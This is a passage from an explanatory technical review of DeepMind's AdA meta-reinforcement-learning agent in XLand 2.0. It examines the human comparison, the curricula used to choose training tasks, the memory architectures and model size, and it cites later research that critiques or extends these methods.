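The team trained the larger, two-player AdA separately and tested it on cooperative tasks. When it played with a copy of itself, its scores on almost 90% of the held-out tasks improved with more trials.

In "Pass over the wall repeatedly", one of Bauer and colleagues' example tasks, two copies of AdA play on opposite sides of an opaque wall, and each can see only its own half of the world. Two of the three initial objects can't be moved, so the players have to make new objects and pass three of them over the wall in a particular order. They did better with eight trials than with one. On tasks like this, the players first explore, sometimes separately and sometimes together. Once they have found a solution, they shorten their routes and share out the work. Training rewarded them only for reaching the common goal, not for dividing the work.

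To test whether a partner helps, Bauer and colleagues selected the 216 of 1,000 test tasks that one player could solve alone and whose goals and rules did not mention a particular player. They compared AdA playing with a copy of itself to AdA playing with a partner that acted at random. AdA played each task with the random partner twice, once in each starting position, and the researchers counted only the better result. Two copies of AdA still did much better, both at the first attempt and after several trials.

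Bauer and colleagues conclude that the copies divide the labour. That is plausible, but some of the gap may arise because a random partner does harm, such as triggering a dead end or knocking an object out of reach. A partner that stood still would have been a cleaner comparison. Playing with a copy is also the easiest kind of teamwork, since both players have learned the same habits, and we can't tell from these results how well AdA would work with a person.

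### The comparison with people

To compare the agent with people, Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 paid players from an internal crowdsourcing pool and had them play the 30 single-player probe tasks. Each player first did 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty to learn the mouse and keyboard controls and how objects behave in XLand.

The researchers can erase AdA's memory after each episode, but not a person's. Someone who had just played a task with one trial would have an advantage when playing it again with three. Each person therefore played each of the 30 tasks in a single episode of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials, with the number of trials varying across tasks. Everyone got the tasks in a different order, with similar ones kept apart, so that the effects of learning carried over between tasks would average out. Technical problems spoiled 3.4% of the 3,000 episodes, which left about 19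 people for each combination of task and number of trials, *k*.

The conditions for people and for AdA differed in several ways:

| | People | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task and *k* | About 19, each by a different person | 50, all by the same network |
| Preparation | 23 practice tasks | 100 billion steps of training |
| Image | 800 by 600 pixels | 72 by 96 pixels |
| Pause before each trial | As long as they liked, to read the goal and visible rules | None |
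| Memory of earlier probe tasks | Kept | Erased |

The sharper image, the pauses and the memory of earlier tasks all favoured the human players. But they played over a network connection, and some reported lag. Because reward depends on reaching the goal quickly, lag can lower scores even when a player knows what to do.

The median score over the 30 tasks rose with more trials for both AdA and the human players. Lag and other differences in control could make the two sets of scores hard to compare, so Bauer and colleagues also plotted the results in a way that removes differences in overall score level. In the January 2023 version of the paper, they divided each group's scores by that group's highest score. In the later conference version, they also subtracted each group's lowest score. AdA's curve lies above the human players' curve in these plots, so Bauer and colleagues conclude that AdA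 improves at least as fast as people do.

This adjustment is reasonable for comparing how soon players improve, but it removes information about how much they improve. A player who goes from 0.1 to 0.2 over several trials would look the same as one who goes from 0.4 to 0.8. A player who learns a little in the second trial and nothing afterwards would appear quicker than one who learns much more over eight trials. The adjusted curves are therefore best read together with the results for individual tasks. On most of these tasks, according to the January version, both AdA and people improved, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few trials.

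People and AdA differed in which tasks they could solve in a few cases. People could solve "Spacer tool", but AdA could not. The player has to bring two objects together by pushing with a different object, without lifting or touching either of the two, and AdA almost never met this kind of situation in training. "Small workstation, all rules visible" was a task that only AdA could solve. The player has to combine eight objects on top of a tall plateau by triggering five rules, some more than once, and a clumsy touch can send an object over the edge. Bauer and colleagues attribute people's failure here to the difficulty of the controls. Because the player can see all the rules from the start, AdA's success shows dexterity and has little to do with how fast it learns.

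Other tasks also had no rules to discover. At least eight of the 30 probe tasks have either no production rules or only visible ones. Some involve finding a way through the terrain, for instance, or remembering where an object was. The overall comparison therefore covers a mixture of abilities, including experimenting with hidden rules.

The probe tasks are also not a completely independent test. AdA never trained on them, but Bauer and colleagues ranked versions of the agent by their median scores on them at each *k*, and used the rankings to choose the training settings for their best agent. Choosing a few settings this way gives AdA far less of an advantage than training on the tasks would, but it still biases the comparison with people somewhat in AdA's favour. Testing on new tasks that had played no part in the choice would have made the result more convincing.

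### What "human timescale" means

"Human timescale" refers to the number of tries a trained player needs. Once trained, AdA gets better at an unfamiliar XLand task over a handful of trials, or a few minutes, as do people who have practised in XLand. The study supports this, with the reservations above. AdA's result was also much harder to achieve than that of the older XLand agents, which needed 100 million more training steps to improve at a single new task.

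When Google DeepMind (2023) presented the work in July 2023, it made the broader claim that AdA can adapt to new problems in a simulated environment "like humans do". But the study compared scores, and two players can improve at the same rate while searching in different ways. Showing that AdA adapts as humans do would require comparing which objects AdA and people try, in what order, and how they respond to a dead end.

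The phrase also doesn't cover the experience that each side needed beforehand. The human players had handled real objects all their lives and then practised on 23 tasks. AdA started from random weights and trained for the equivalent of about 420 years of play. During the first part of that training, it also learned from a teacher agent that had trained for roughly another century of play.

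## What did the automatic choice of training tasks contribute?

AdA trained for 100 billion steps, the equivalent of 420 years of play, which is too short to try every task in its pool of 25 billion. Even if every episode had been a single trial of the shortest length, 75 steps, AdA would have tried only about 1.3 billion tasks, or 5%. Most episodes were longer, so the true share was smaller, and the choice of tasks therefore matters. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares the simplest method, uniform sampling, which gives every task the same chance, with two automatic curricula, no-op filtering and prioritised level replay. Both curricula continually search for tasks that AdA can learn from at its current level.

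### Why random tasks teach little

If AdA never solves a task, it never earns a reward on it, so training has no basis for reinforcing one action over another. Suppose that early in training AdA has a one-in-five chance of completing each step of a four-step chain before time runs out. It then reaches the goal in one trial out of 625 on average, and the other 624 earn nothing because XLand gives no reward for partial progress.

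A task that AdA already solves quickly every time is also of little use, since there is little left to improve. Some tasks are solved before the avatar even moves, as can happen when the goal is for two objects *not* to be near each other.

Bauer and colleagues expect most randomly drawn tasks to be too hard or too easy. The set of suitable tasks also changes as AdA improves, so a selection made before training would soon go out of date. Both automatic curricula therefore test tasks on the current version of AdA.

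### No-op filtering

No-op filtering extends a method that DeepMind had used to train the original XLand agents. When a task comes up from the pool, AdA plays it ten times, with one trial each time. A "no-op" policy, which never does anything, also plays it ten times. AdA's weights don't change in response to this play. The task goes into training only if the results pass four tests:

- *No-op limit.* The no-op policy's best run scores at most 1.1 times the trial duration.
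- *Not too easy.* At most five of AdA's ten runs score 0.4 of the trial duration or more.
- *Different from no-op.* At least one of AdA's runs beats the best no-op run by 0.01 of the trial duration, or at least three fall below the worst no-op run by that much.
- *Varied results.* AdA's best and worst runs differ by at least 0.01 of the trial duration.

Assuming one unit of reward for each second the goal holds, 0.4 of the duration of a 20-second trial is 8 units of reward, and 0.01 is 0.2 units. The table applies the tests to three invented tasks. The no-op policy earns nothing on them, so all three pass the no-op limit.

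| AdA's rewards in ten runs | Not too easy | Different from no-op | Varied results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in all ten | Pass | Fail | Fail | Rejected |
| 0 in eight, 3 in one, 10 in one | Pass | Pass | Pass | Admitted |
| 12 in eight, 0 in two | Fail | Pass | Pass | Rejected |

One lucky run in ten is enough for a task to be selected. AdA then plays the task for 30 episodes, now with several trials in each, and learns from all of them. A task that AdA always solves, but slowly, can also be selected. If AdA earns between 5 and 7 in every run, no run reaches 8, and the results vary enough for the task to pass.

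The published no-op limit of 1.1 can't exclude any task if reward and duration are in the same units, because a player whose goal holds for the whole trial earns only 1.0 times the duration. The conference version of the paper gives the same value. It may be a misprint, or the DeepMind team may have switched the test off on purpose. A good reason to do so would be to keep tasks like "Don't act", in which the no-op policy earns the full reward. A limit below 1.0 would have removed all such tasks. Without one, if AdA keeps disturbing the objects and does worse in most of its runs, the task can still pass the other three tests, and AdA gets a chance to learn to leave things alone.

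The requirement to differ from the no-op policy can also exclude tasks from which AdA has much to learn. Suppose the goal is to see a black cube that is visible from only some starting directions. A motionless player earns the full reward if it starts facing the cube and nothing if it starts facing away. If both happen within the ten no-op runs, AdA cannot score above the best run or below the worst, so the task fails the test.

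A more important limitation is that the filter selects tasks based only on first attempts. In the three-sphere task from the section on repeated trials, even a player with perfect memory succeeds only a third of the time in trial 1, so the task would usually still pass the filter after AdA had learned to always find the right sphere by trial 3.

### Prioritised level replay

Bauer and colleagues trained both main AdA agents with a curriculum adapted from an existing method, prioritised level replay (PLR). PLR keeps an archive of up to 1,000 tasks that currently seem most worth practising. With probability 0.2, the next task comes from the archive and AdA trains on it. Otherwise, it is a new random task from the pool, which AdA plays only so that the program can score it. The new task enters the archive if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring task there, which it replaces if the archive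 is full.

A replay lasts 30 trials, while a new task gets a single evaluation, so most of AdA's play still goes into training. The choice among archived tasks depends mainly on their scores, but also on how long ago each was last played, because a task could otherwise keep a score from when AdA was much weaker. A task can stay in the archive as long as its score remains high.

Ideally the score would be AdA's regret, the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would earn on the task and the reward that AdA earns. Nobody knows the best policy for an XLand task, so PLR needs a stand-in. Bauer and colleagues use the temporal-difference (TD) error. At each step, AdA's network estimates the value $\hat v$, the discounted reward still to come. One step later it has received a reward $r$ and made a new estimate, and the TD error measures how far the two estimates disagree:

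$$\left| r_t + \gamma \hat v_{t+1} - \hat v_t \right|.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. If AdA predicts it will make a black cube and then loses the only purple sphere to a dead end, its value estimate drops and the error is large. The error is close to zero when everything goes as predicted.

This measures surprise, which can differ greatly from regret. On a solvable task that AdA always fails, regret is at its maximum. Once AdA's value function predicts the failure, though, the TD error is near zero and the task gets a low priority. That may be useful, since AdA couldn't learn much from such a task yet.

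### Why only the last trial counts

PLR was originally designed for single trials. With several trials, an agent that explores well will make prediction errors in the early ones, because it hasn't yet seen the results of its experiments.

In the three-sphere task, a perfect player's expected remaining reward is 2 at the start, 1.5 after one failure and 1 after two. A correct first guess brings a reward of 1 with an expected 2 still to come, so the TD error is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. A wrong first guess gives 0 + 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, or 0.5 in absolute value. The average absolute error is 2/3 in trial 1, 1/3 in trial 2 and zero in trial 3. This player has nothing left to learn, but a score based on the first trial, or on the average of all three, would still make the task look worth practising.

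Bauer and colleagues therefore score a task only by the error in the last trial. They found that this led to better performance and faster learning than using the first trial or the average. They say the likely reason is that high error after several trials is a sign of a poor policy, while high error early on may just reflect exploration. In episodes with only one trial, however, errors from exploring still count, because that trial is also the last.

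Two adjustments make the scores comparable. The program averages the error over the steps of the last trial, so that long trials don't get higher scores merely for being long. It then compares this average, $\tilde f_k$, with recent results for the same trial index:

$$f_k = \frac{\tilde f_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the error in trial $k$. Without this step, short episodes would dominate the archive, because their last trials tend to have larger errors. Suppose the error in trial 1 averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and in trial 6 it averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04. A one-trial task with an error of 0.34 then scores 0.4, and a six-trial task with an error of 0.18 scores 2.0. The six-trial task gets priority because its error is unusually high for a player who has had five trials to learn.

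The DeepMind team also tried two scores based on AdA's learned model, which predicts what will happen a few steps ahead. One score compared the value predicted for the next step with the value estimated on arrival, and did worse than the TD error. The other compared predicted and actual action probabilities. It matched the TD error over 13 trials but did worse on first attempts. The team chose the TD error, but noted that it typically grows as an agent earns more reward. This could prioritize tasks that AdA already plays well.

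### How the curricula compared

Bauer and colleagues trained agents with uniform sampling, no-op filtering and PLR, and compared their median last-trial scores. Both automatic curricula did far better than uniform sampling, on first attempts as well as after several trials. PLR also did better than no-op filtering, and its lead was larger in episodes with many trials. Each result comes from one training run, which Bauer and colleagues justify by the small differences they saw between repeated runs of AdA.

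AdA learned faster per training step with either curriculum than with uniform sampling, and PLR was especially efficient early on. This measure somewhat favors the curricula because it leaves out the computation used to test tasks, including those AdA never trains on. But both still beat uniform sampling when Bauer and colleagues counted all the computation. By that measure, no-op filtering had a slight lead over PLR at the start and fell behind later. The researchers suggest that no-op filtering's ten test runs per task, compared with one for PLR, take more computation but find better tasks early in training.

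The curricula also selected simple tasks at first and more complex ones later, as measured by the number of production rules and other signs of difficulty. Neither method explicitly favoured complexity. As AdA mastered simple tasks, those tasks stopped passing the filter or scoring highly, and harder ones replaced them.

PLR differs from no-op filtering in how it scores tasks, in letting tasks return repeatedly, and in judging them by the last trial instead of the first. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of regret, although Bauer and colleagues conclude from PLR's lead that a curriculum based on regret is especially helpful for learning to adapt over many trials. Judging tasks by the last trial could by itself explain the larger lead at high trial counts, since it steers training towards tasks that AdA still plays badly after several attempts. A version of no-op filtering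 that also used the last trial would have helped to separate these explanations.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better exploration. Training can only reinforce experiments that lead to reward, and a good curriculum gives AdA more tasks where they sometimes do than uniform sampling would. The curriculum therefore plausibly made AdA better at exploring. But the last-trial score also rises if AdA steers the avatar more accurately, remembers locations better or takes a shorter route, and the large gain on first attempts suggests that some of the benefit came from such general skills. None of the comparisons counted how many new combinations each agent tried or how often it repeated a fatal one, so they can't separate exploration from these other skills.

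### Later criticism of regret estimates

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) later questioned, in *No Regrets*, whether stand-ins for regret pick useful tasks. They examined two stand-ins that are common in PLR. Positive value loss averages an agent's prediction errors but counts only those where the outcome was better than the agent expected. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the agent's value estimates with the highest return it has ever had on the task.

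The team tested whether these scores identified levels with high "learnability", defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. Learnability is zero for impossible and mastered levels and peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The test used 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation problem, with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability, and positive value loss correlated only weakly. The archives that PLR built from these scores consisted mostly of mastered levels, with average success rates of about 85% and an average learnability of 0.01 to 0.02.

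Rutherford and colleagues then developed Sampling for Learnability, which plays many random levels, estimates the success rate $p$ on each and trains on those with the highest learnability, $p(1-p)$. The levels it selected had an average learnability of 0.22. The method outperformed PLR on several problems, including XLand-MiniGrid, a two-dimensional grid world with XLand-like goals and rules, where agents also learn over repeated attempts. On XLand-MiniGrid, it also beat uniform sampling and took about the same computing time as PLR.

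This result is the most relevant one for AdA, but the PLR in that experiment wasn't AdA's. It scored tasks by maximum Monte Carlo, while AdA's version uses the absolute TD error in the last trial. A simple calculation suggests that this difference could matter. Take a task that succeeds with probability $p$ and pays 1, with the outcome revealed in a single step. If the agent's value estimate is exactly $p$, its average absolute error is

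$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p),$$

or twice the learnability. So with accurate value estimates, AdA's score and learnability would rank such tasks identically. Positive value loss would also give the same ranking in this case, as it counts only the first of the two terms. If the agent can't tell hard tasks from easy ones and always estimates 0.5, however, positive value loss becomes $0.5p$ and favours mastered tasks. The absolute error becomes 0.5 for every task and favours none.

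Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates caused the problem, because their robot saw little of its surroundings. AdA also has a limited view, but by the last trial it has seen how its earlier attempts went, which should help it predict how the next one will go. Judging tasks by the last trial may therefore have protected AdA from part of the problem. Its estimates can still be wrong, and TD errors tend to grow with reward, which is a bias in the same direction as the one Rutherford and colleagues found. Measuring how often AdA solves the tasks in its archive would test directly for the problem. The published measurements track the complexity of the selected tasks, which can't show whether the problem occurred, because AdA may already have mastered a complex task.

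This criticism mostly doesn't apply to no-op filtering, because it doesn't use value estimates. No-op filtering already resembles a learnability filter. The next table shows this for tasks where every success scores at least 0.4 of the trial duration and every failure scores nothing. The chances in the table are calculated from the four tests, again assuming that the no-op policy earns nothing.

| AdA's success rate | Chance of passing the no-op tests | Learnability |
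|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 3% | 0.16 |

The filter favours harder tasks, while learnability treats success rates of 20% and 80% alike. PLR still did better than this filter in XLand 2.0, which is some evidence for DeepMind's choice. But the filter measured success in the first trial only, so we can't infer from this result how PLR would compare with learnability measured in the last trial. Rewards in XLand 2.0 also depend on how soon the player reaches the goal, whereas $p(1-p)$ requires a clear success or failure. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the reward in such cases.

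Since then, some researchers have adopted learnability and others have tried to improve the regret estimates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by $p(1-p)$, citing the findings of Rutherford and colleagues. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which concerns language models that solve reasoning problems, sets regret to zero for problems a model never solves and to one minus the success rate for all others. A problem solved in two of ten attempts scores 0.8 and one solved in eight scores 0.2, so this measure favours harder problems, as no-op filtering does.

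*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) argues that positive value loss misses difficult levels because they tend to go worse than the agent expected. AdA's score avoids this fault because it uses absolute error, which counts results that are worse than expected as well as those that are better. *TRACED* (2025) adds errors in predicting the environment's next state to positive value loss. DeepMind's model-based scores drew on a similar idea, but they replaced the TD error instead of supplementing it, so their failure to beat it is not evidence against TRACED's combination.

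A more basic doubt is whether AdA's curricula helped because they adapted to the agent or merely because they began with simple tasks. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) examines the same question about curricula in a benchmark with simulated four-legged robots. Bauer and colleagues compared AdA's curricula only with uniform sampling from the whole pool. A fixed schedule that moved from few production rules to many, without testing AdA, might have achieved part of the same gain.

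## What did the agent's memory contribute?

A good curriculum gives AdA tasks in which a discovery in one trial helps in the next, but AdA benefits only if it still has the discovery in memory.

To do better in trial 2 of "Wrong pair disappears" than in trial 1, AdA has to remember which two objects it brought together, what happened when they met, and where it found them. After the reset, the current image doesn't show what happened in trial 1, and much of the world is out of view. AdA doesn't have to remember the goal or the time left, because it receives both at every step.

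The gap between learning something and needing it can be long. A 20-second trial takes 150 steps, so if AdA learns a fact midway through trial 1, it may see about 150 more images before needing it. In an episode of six 40-second trials, the gap can approach 1,800 steps. The avatar is only walking around during most of those steps, so the memory has to preserve a few important moments among hundreds of unimportant ones.

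### Three kinds of memory

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares three memory designs. Each takes a list of numbers summarising the current observation and outputs another list, which the rest of the network uses to compute action probabilities and value estimates.

The simplest is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network. It keeps one list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and partly overwrites it at every step:

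$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t.$$

Here $\tilde h_t$ is the proposed new content, and the gate $z_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to write. The network computes a separate gate for each number in the list. Old content fades as later rewards do under a discount factor. If a gate stays at 0.01, hardly any of the old content survives one of the longest trials. To carry a discovery into the next trial, a GRU must therefore learn to keep certain gates almost completely shut for hundreds of steps.

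The second design adds attention, a way of looking things up in a store of past activations (an activation is the list of numbers that part of a network produces at a given step). The network turns its current state into a query $q$, and each stored activation into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query with every key and returns a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})},$$

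where $d$ is the length of the query. If three stored moments match the query with scores of 4, 1 and 1 after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the first gets 91% of the weight. A stored moment doesn't fade with age, so an agent that picks up an object can in principle retrieve the moment when that object vanished in an earlier trial as easily as something it saw a second ago.

Bauer and colleagues gave this GRU a store of 64 activations, saving one every eight steps, so it reached back 512 steps, or 68 seconds. They chose these numbers as a compromise between performance and speed. Even so, the design ran more slowly than a Transformer of the same size.

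AdA uses the third design, Transformer-XL. It relies on attention alone, in six stacked layers, and has no hidden state to overwrite. To avoid recomputing the whole past at every step, the program caches each layer's inputs from the last 300 steps.

A single layer can attend to only the previous 300 steps, or 40 seconds, but stacking layers extends this range. The second layer attends to first-layer outputs from up to 300 steps ago, which already draw on the 300 steps before them. Each layer adds another 300 steps, so six layers reach back 1,800 steps, or four minutes, the length of the longest episodes in standard training.

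The figure of 1,800 is a theoretical maximum. Information from 900 steps ago can reach the present only in stages. The first layer has to pick it up within 300 steps, the second layer has to pick it up from there, and so on. If the network hasn't learned to pass the information on, it is lost. Still, this route takes only a few stages, while a GRU has to preserve the same information through 900 updates.

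### Attention made the difference in XLand

Bauer and colleagues trained three agents, one with a plain GRU as its memory, one with a GRU plus attention, and one with a Transformer-XL. Each had 76 million parameters and trained for 50 billion steps, without a teacher, on tasks that no-op filtering selected from the pool of 25 billion. The Transformer-XL agent did best, and the plain GRU agent failed to adapt over repeated trials. Adding attention to the GRU closed most of the gap between the two.

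The two GRU agents had the same type of recurrent network and the same total size, so comparing them gives good evidence that looking up stored moments helps in XLand. Bauer and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that recurrent networks "are not capable of adaptation" in this task space. One run of one GRU can't establish that, and the comparison may have put that GRU at a disadvantage.

One difference is the amount of memory. Parameters determine how a network processes information, not how much it can store. A Transformer-XL of this size caches 300 lists of 576 numbers in each of six layers, about a million numbers in all. A one-layer GRU with as many parameters as the Transformer part, 23 million, would have a hidden state of roughly 2,000 numbers. So the agents were the same size, but the Transformer-XL agent probably had about 500 times as much room to store its past.

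The length of the training sequences may matter too. The agent was trained on sequences of 80 steps, less than 11 seconds of play, and training usually traces errors back only within a sequence. If this was the case here, training would rarely have directly reinforced a GRU for storing a fact in trial 1 that it used in trial 2. It could have done so indirectly, since remembering a discovery also improves the GRU's value estimates straight away. This is easier to learn with attention, because the older activations are still stored and the agent only has to learn which of them to look up. The published comparison doesn't include a GRU trained on longer sequences, which would have tested this explanation.

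A smaller concern is that each result comes from a single run, as in the curriculum comparison. Bauer and colleagues trained five 76-million-parameter versions of AdA from different random starting weights, and the median scores varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04, but results with a plain GRU might vary more.

Attention isn't enough on its own, either. Bauer and colleagues note that a small Transformer trained by meta-RL did only marginally better than a random heuristic in Alchemy, an earlier DeepMind set of tasks that inspired the production rules.

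### Why memory longer than the episode helped

In a separate experiment, the DeepMind team varied the size of the Transformer-XL cache. The agents again had 76 million parameters, but they initially learned from a teacher and trained for 25 billion steps on a smaller pool of 200 million tasks.

| Cached steps per layer | What one layer can see | Theoretical reach of six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 seconds | 600 steps (1 min 20 s) |
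| 300 | 40 seconds | 1,800 steps (4 min) |
| 500 | 67 seconds | 3,000 steps (6 min 40 s) |
| 700 | 93 seconds | 4,200 steps (9 min 20 s) |

Agents with longer memories scored higher. The benefit was larger in episodes with more trials, as expected if memory mainly helps an agent use earlier trials. It was also larger at the 20th percentile than at the median, so longer memory helped most on the tasks where the agents did worst.

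More surprisingly, scores in five-trial episodes kept rising as the memory's theoretical reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though five trials take at most 1,500 steps. Bauer and colleagues infer that the network uses activations directly in the cache more easily than information passed through several layers. The middle column of the table fits this explanation, since one layer can access at most a single 40-second trial with 300 cached steps, but more than two with 700.

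A larger cache also requires more computation, with each action taking six times as much at 700 cached steps as at 100. Bauer and colleagues therefore compared the agents after equal total computation, when the agent with the shortest memory had trained for 31 billion steps and the one with the longest for 8 billion. Agents with longer memory still had an advantage, so the benefit did not come only from a larger training budget, though they still did more computation per decision.

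### Episodes of half an hour

Agents trained on episodes of one to six trials keep improving up to about 13 trials and then stop. They may have lost their early experience by then, because 13 of the longest trials take 3,900 steps, more than twice the reach of the standard memory. Or they may never have learned to use so many trials, because their training episodes never had more than six.

To separate these explanations, the DeepMind team varied the number of training trials and the length of memory independently. Some agents trained on up to 24 trials instead of six. Some had a memory of 7,200 steps, just enough for 24 trials of 40 seconds, instead of 1,800. All had 76 million parameters and trained for 50 billion steps on the pool of 200 million tasks.

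Extra computation could itself have improved performance, so the team lengthened the memory without adding any. They kept the cache the same size but spread its contents over four times as much experience. Consecutive images in XLand are very similar, so the Transformer can skip most of them without losing much. To preserve brief events that fall between the sampled steps, a GRU first processes every step and summarises the recent past, and the Transformer samples from these summaries. A control agent with the added GRU but no skipping performed about the same as the standard design.

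| Training trials | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | 1,800 steps | Stops improving after about 13 trials |
| Up to 6 | 7,200 steps | No better |
| Up to 24 | 1,800 steps | Clearly better in later trials |
| Up to 24 | 7,200 steps | Best, with adaptation over many more trials |

Training on more trials had the largest effect, and longer memory helped only when combined with it. Bauer and colleagues explain that an agent trained on short episodes has never learned to use the extra memory. With both changes, agents adapted over episodes of more than half an hour on the longest tasks, where 48 trials of 40 seconds each take 32 minutes. At 10 seconds each, 48 trials take eight minutes.

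This result also complicates the explanation for the previous experiment. Skipping steps lets one layer look back 160 seconds instead of 40, but this didn't help the agent trained on six trials, even though its training episodes lasted up to four minutes. It should have helped if direct access to older activations were all that mattered. Perhaps the coarser record loses detail, which cancels the gain. Or perhaps larger caches helped partly by giving the agents more activations to use at each decision, and not only by reaching further back.

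### Does the agent use more than the previous trial?

Bauer and colleagues conclude from the 24-trial experiment that AdA can combine knowledge from many trials, rather than relying on a simple strategy based only on the previous trial.

Improvement over dozens of trials would not be enough to establish that the agent remembers anything older than its last successful route. It could repeat that route with a small change, keep the change if it saved time, and continue to improve, because its latest route would already contain the benefit of all the earlier changes. Training on longer episodes could teach it to do this better.

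Among agents trained on up to 24 trials, those with a theoretical memory reach of 7,200 steps did better than those with a reach of 1,800. A strategy based only on the previous trial should gain little from the longer memory, because even at the end of a 40-second trial, the start of the previous one is only 600 steps back, well within the shorter reach.

Halfway through a 40-second trial, one layer of the standard memory has direct access only as far back as the midpoint of the previous trial, although the memory's theoretical reach is longer. With skipping, the layer can access all of the previous trial and more, which could help even an agent that uses nothing earlier. But this should also have helped the agents trained on six trials, and they didn't improve. On balance, the evidence favours Bauer and colleagues' conclusion that the agents used several earlier trials, at least on some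 tasks. It doesn't show how many trials they used or what information they took from them, since remembering only which pairs they had already tried would be enough to produce a benefit.

The conclusion is also about agents other than the main AdA, which trained on at most six trials and had the standard memory. Someone could test the main agent directly by erasing its memory of everything before the previous trial and measuring how much its score falls.

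In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) altered the memory of a different agent, which repeatedly had to find a hidden key and then a door in a dark room. Erasing the agent's summary of earlier experience removed the benefit of having one. When they replaced the summary with one from another room, the agent went to where the key had been in that room. This is much stronger evidence of what an agent's memory contains than a comparison of scores, and a similar experiment with AdA could show which facts it carries from trial to trial.

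### Recurrent memory after AdA

The GRU's failure in XLand does not rule out recurrent memory for meta-RL. Recurrent networks had already learned to adapt in bandit and maze tasks in 2016, and newer results depend considerably on the task and on how long the agent must keep acting.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) notes that Transformers have become more common. Some of the reasons are practical. *From Memories to Maps* (2025), which studies how Transformers learn in context, uses a Transformer partly because such models are easy to train and scale. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* cites their long memory, which earlier work had demonstrated over as many as 1,500 steps.

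Wang, Xue and colleagues compared a GRU with a Transformer that keeps its full history, using the same learning algorithm and amount of training for both. They also tested their own design, Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM). It attends to up to 32 recent steps and keeps everything older in a short summary, which it rewrites every 32 steps. Besides the key-and-door task, the agents had to reach goals in a hidden maze without knowing which action moved them in which direction. Training tasks lasted 500 steps. The researchers then froze the agents' weights and let them continue for 4,000 steps in the same room or maze.

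| | Doors reached in 500 steps | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 steps | Share of maze goals reached in 500 steps | Maze goals, last 500 of 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 0.64 | 19.1 |
| Full-history Transformer | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| RSM | 29.1 | 46.0 | 0.80 | 26.6 |

At the length used in training, the GRU was about as good as the Transformer at finding doors and worse in the maze. Over 4,000 steps, the GRU was far better at both, although its memory takes up 3.1 kilobytes and the Transformer's grew to 24.6 megabytes. The Transformer may have declined simply because its history became much longer than any in its training. AdA has a fixed-size cache, so AdA would not necessarily decline in the same way, and it did keep improving well past the six trials used in its training.

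Wang, Xue and colleagues trained their agents on complete 500-step tasks, so learning could connect a late reward to an early discovery, while AdA trained on 80-step pieces. This difference may partly explain why the GRU succeeded in their study but failed in XLand. The tasks may also explain some of it, since a small grid is far simpler than a 3D world seen through images.

Rankings can also change with the form of a single task. Pleines and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of recurrent and attention-based agents can reverse when a memory task has no fixed end.

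State-space models are another alternative. Like a GRU, they carry a fixed amount of information from step to step, but their simpler update rule lets a computer process long training sequences in parallel. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposed them for this kind of agent two months after DeepMind presented AdA. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) used a state-space model to train agents that learn over repeated trials, citing evidence that such models beat ordinary recurrent networks on memory tasks and that their computing time grows more slowly with sequence length than a Transformer's. AdA's long-episode version combines a GRU, which summarises the last few moments, with attention, which retrieves older ones. RSM does the reverse, using attention for recent steps and a recurrent summary for the distant past.

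## What did model size, task variety and distillation contribute?

A long memory helps only if the network has learned to use it. How well AdA's network learned also depended on its size, the variety of its training tasks, and the teacher it imitated at the start. Bauer and colleagues varied each of these in turn and found that their effects depended on one another, and that a larger network helped only under certain conditions.

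### Seven sizes of network

To test the effect of model size, the DeepMind team trained seven agents whose Transformers ranged from 6 million to 265 million parameters (41 million to 533 million for the whole network). The Transformers differed in width, the length of the lists of numbers that pass between layers. All had six layers, because adding layers would also have extended the memory's reach. Each agent began by imitating the same teacher, which had a 23-million-parameter Transformer, and trained for 75 billion steps on tasks that no-op filtering selected from the pool of 25 billion.

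Larger networks scored higher, and the gain was greater in episodes with more trials. It was also greater at the 20th percentile than at the median, so extra parameters helped more on harder tasks. Bauer and colleagues conclude that increasing model size particularly improves adaptation, as opposed to performance on the first attempt.

Part of that difference would arise even if larger networks were simply better at everything. Hidden rules limit what any network can achieve in trial 1. In the three-sphere task, for example, even a perfect player has to guess at first. Better steering or vision can therefore raise the score more late in an episode than early on.

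### How much of a scaling law?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's performance from its size or another resource. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* plots the logarithm of the number of Transformer parameters $N$ against $-\log(1-S)$, where $S$ is the score, and the points lie roughly on a straight line. A straight line on those axes corresponds to a power law for the shortfall from a perfect score:

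$$1 - S \approx c\,N^{-\alpha},$$

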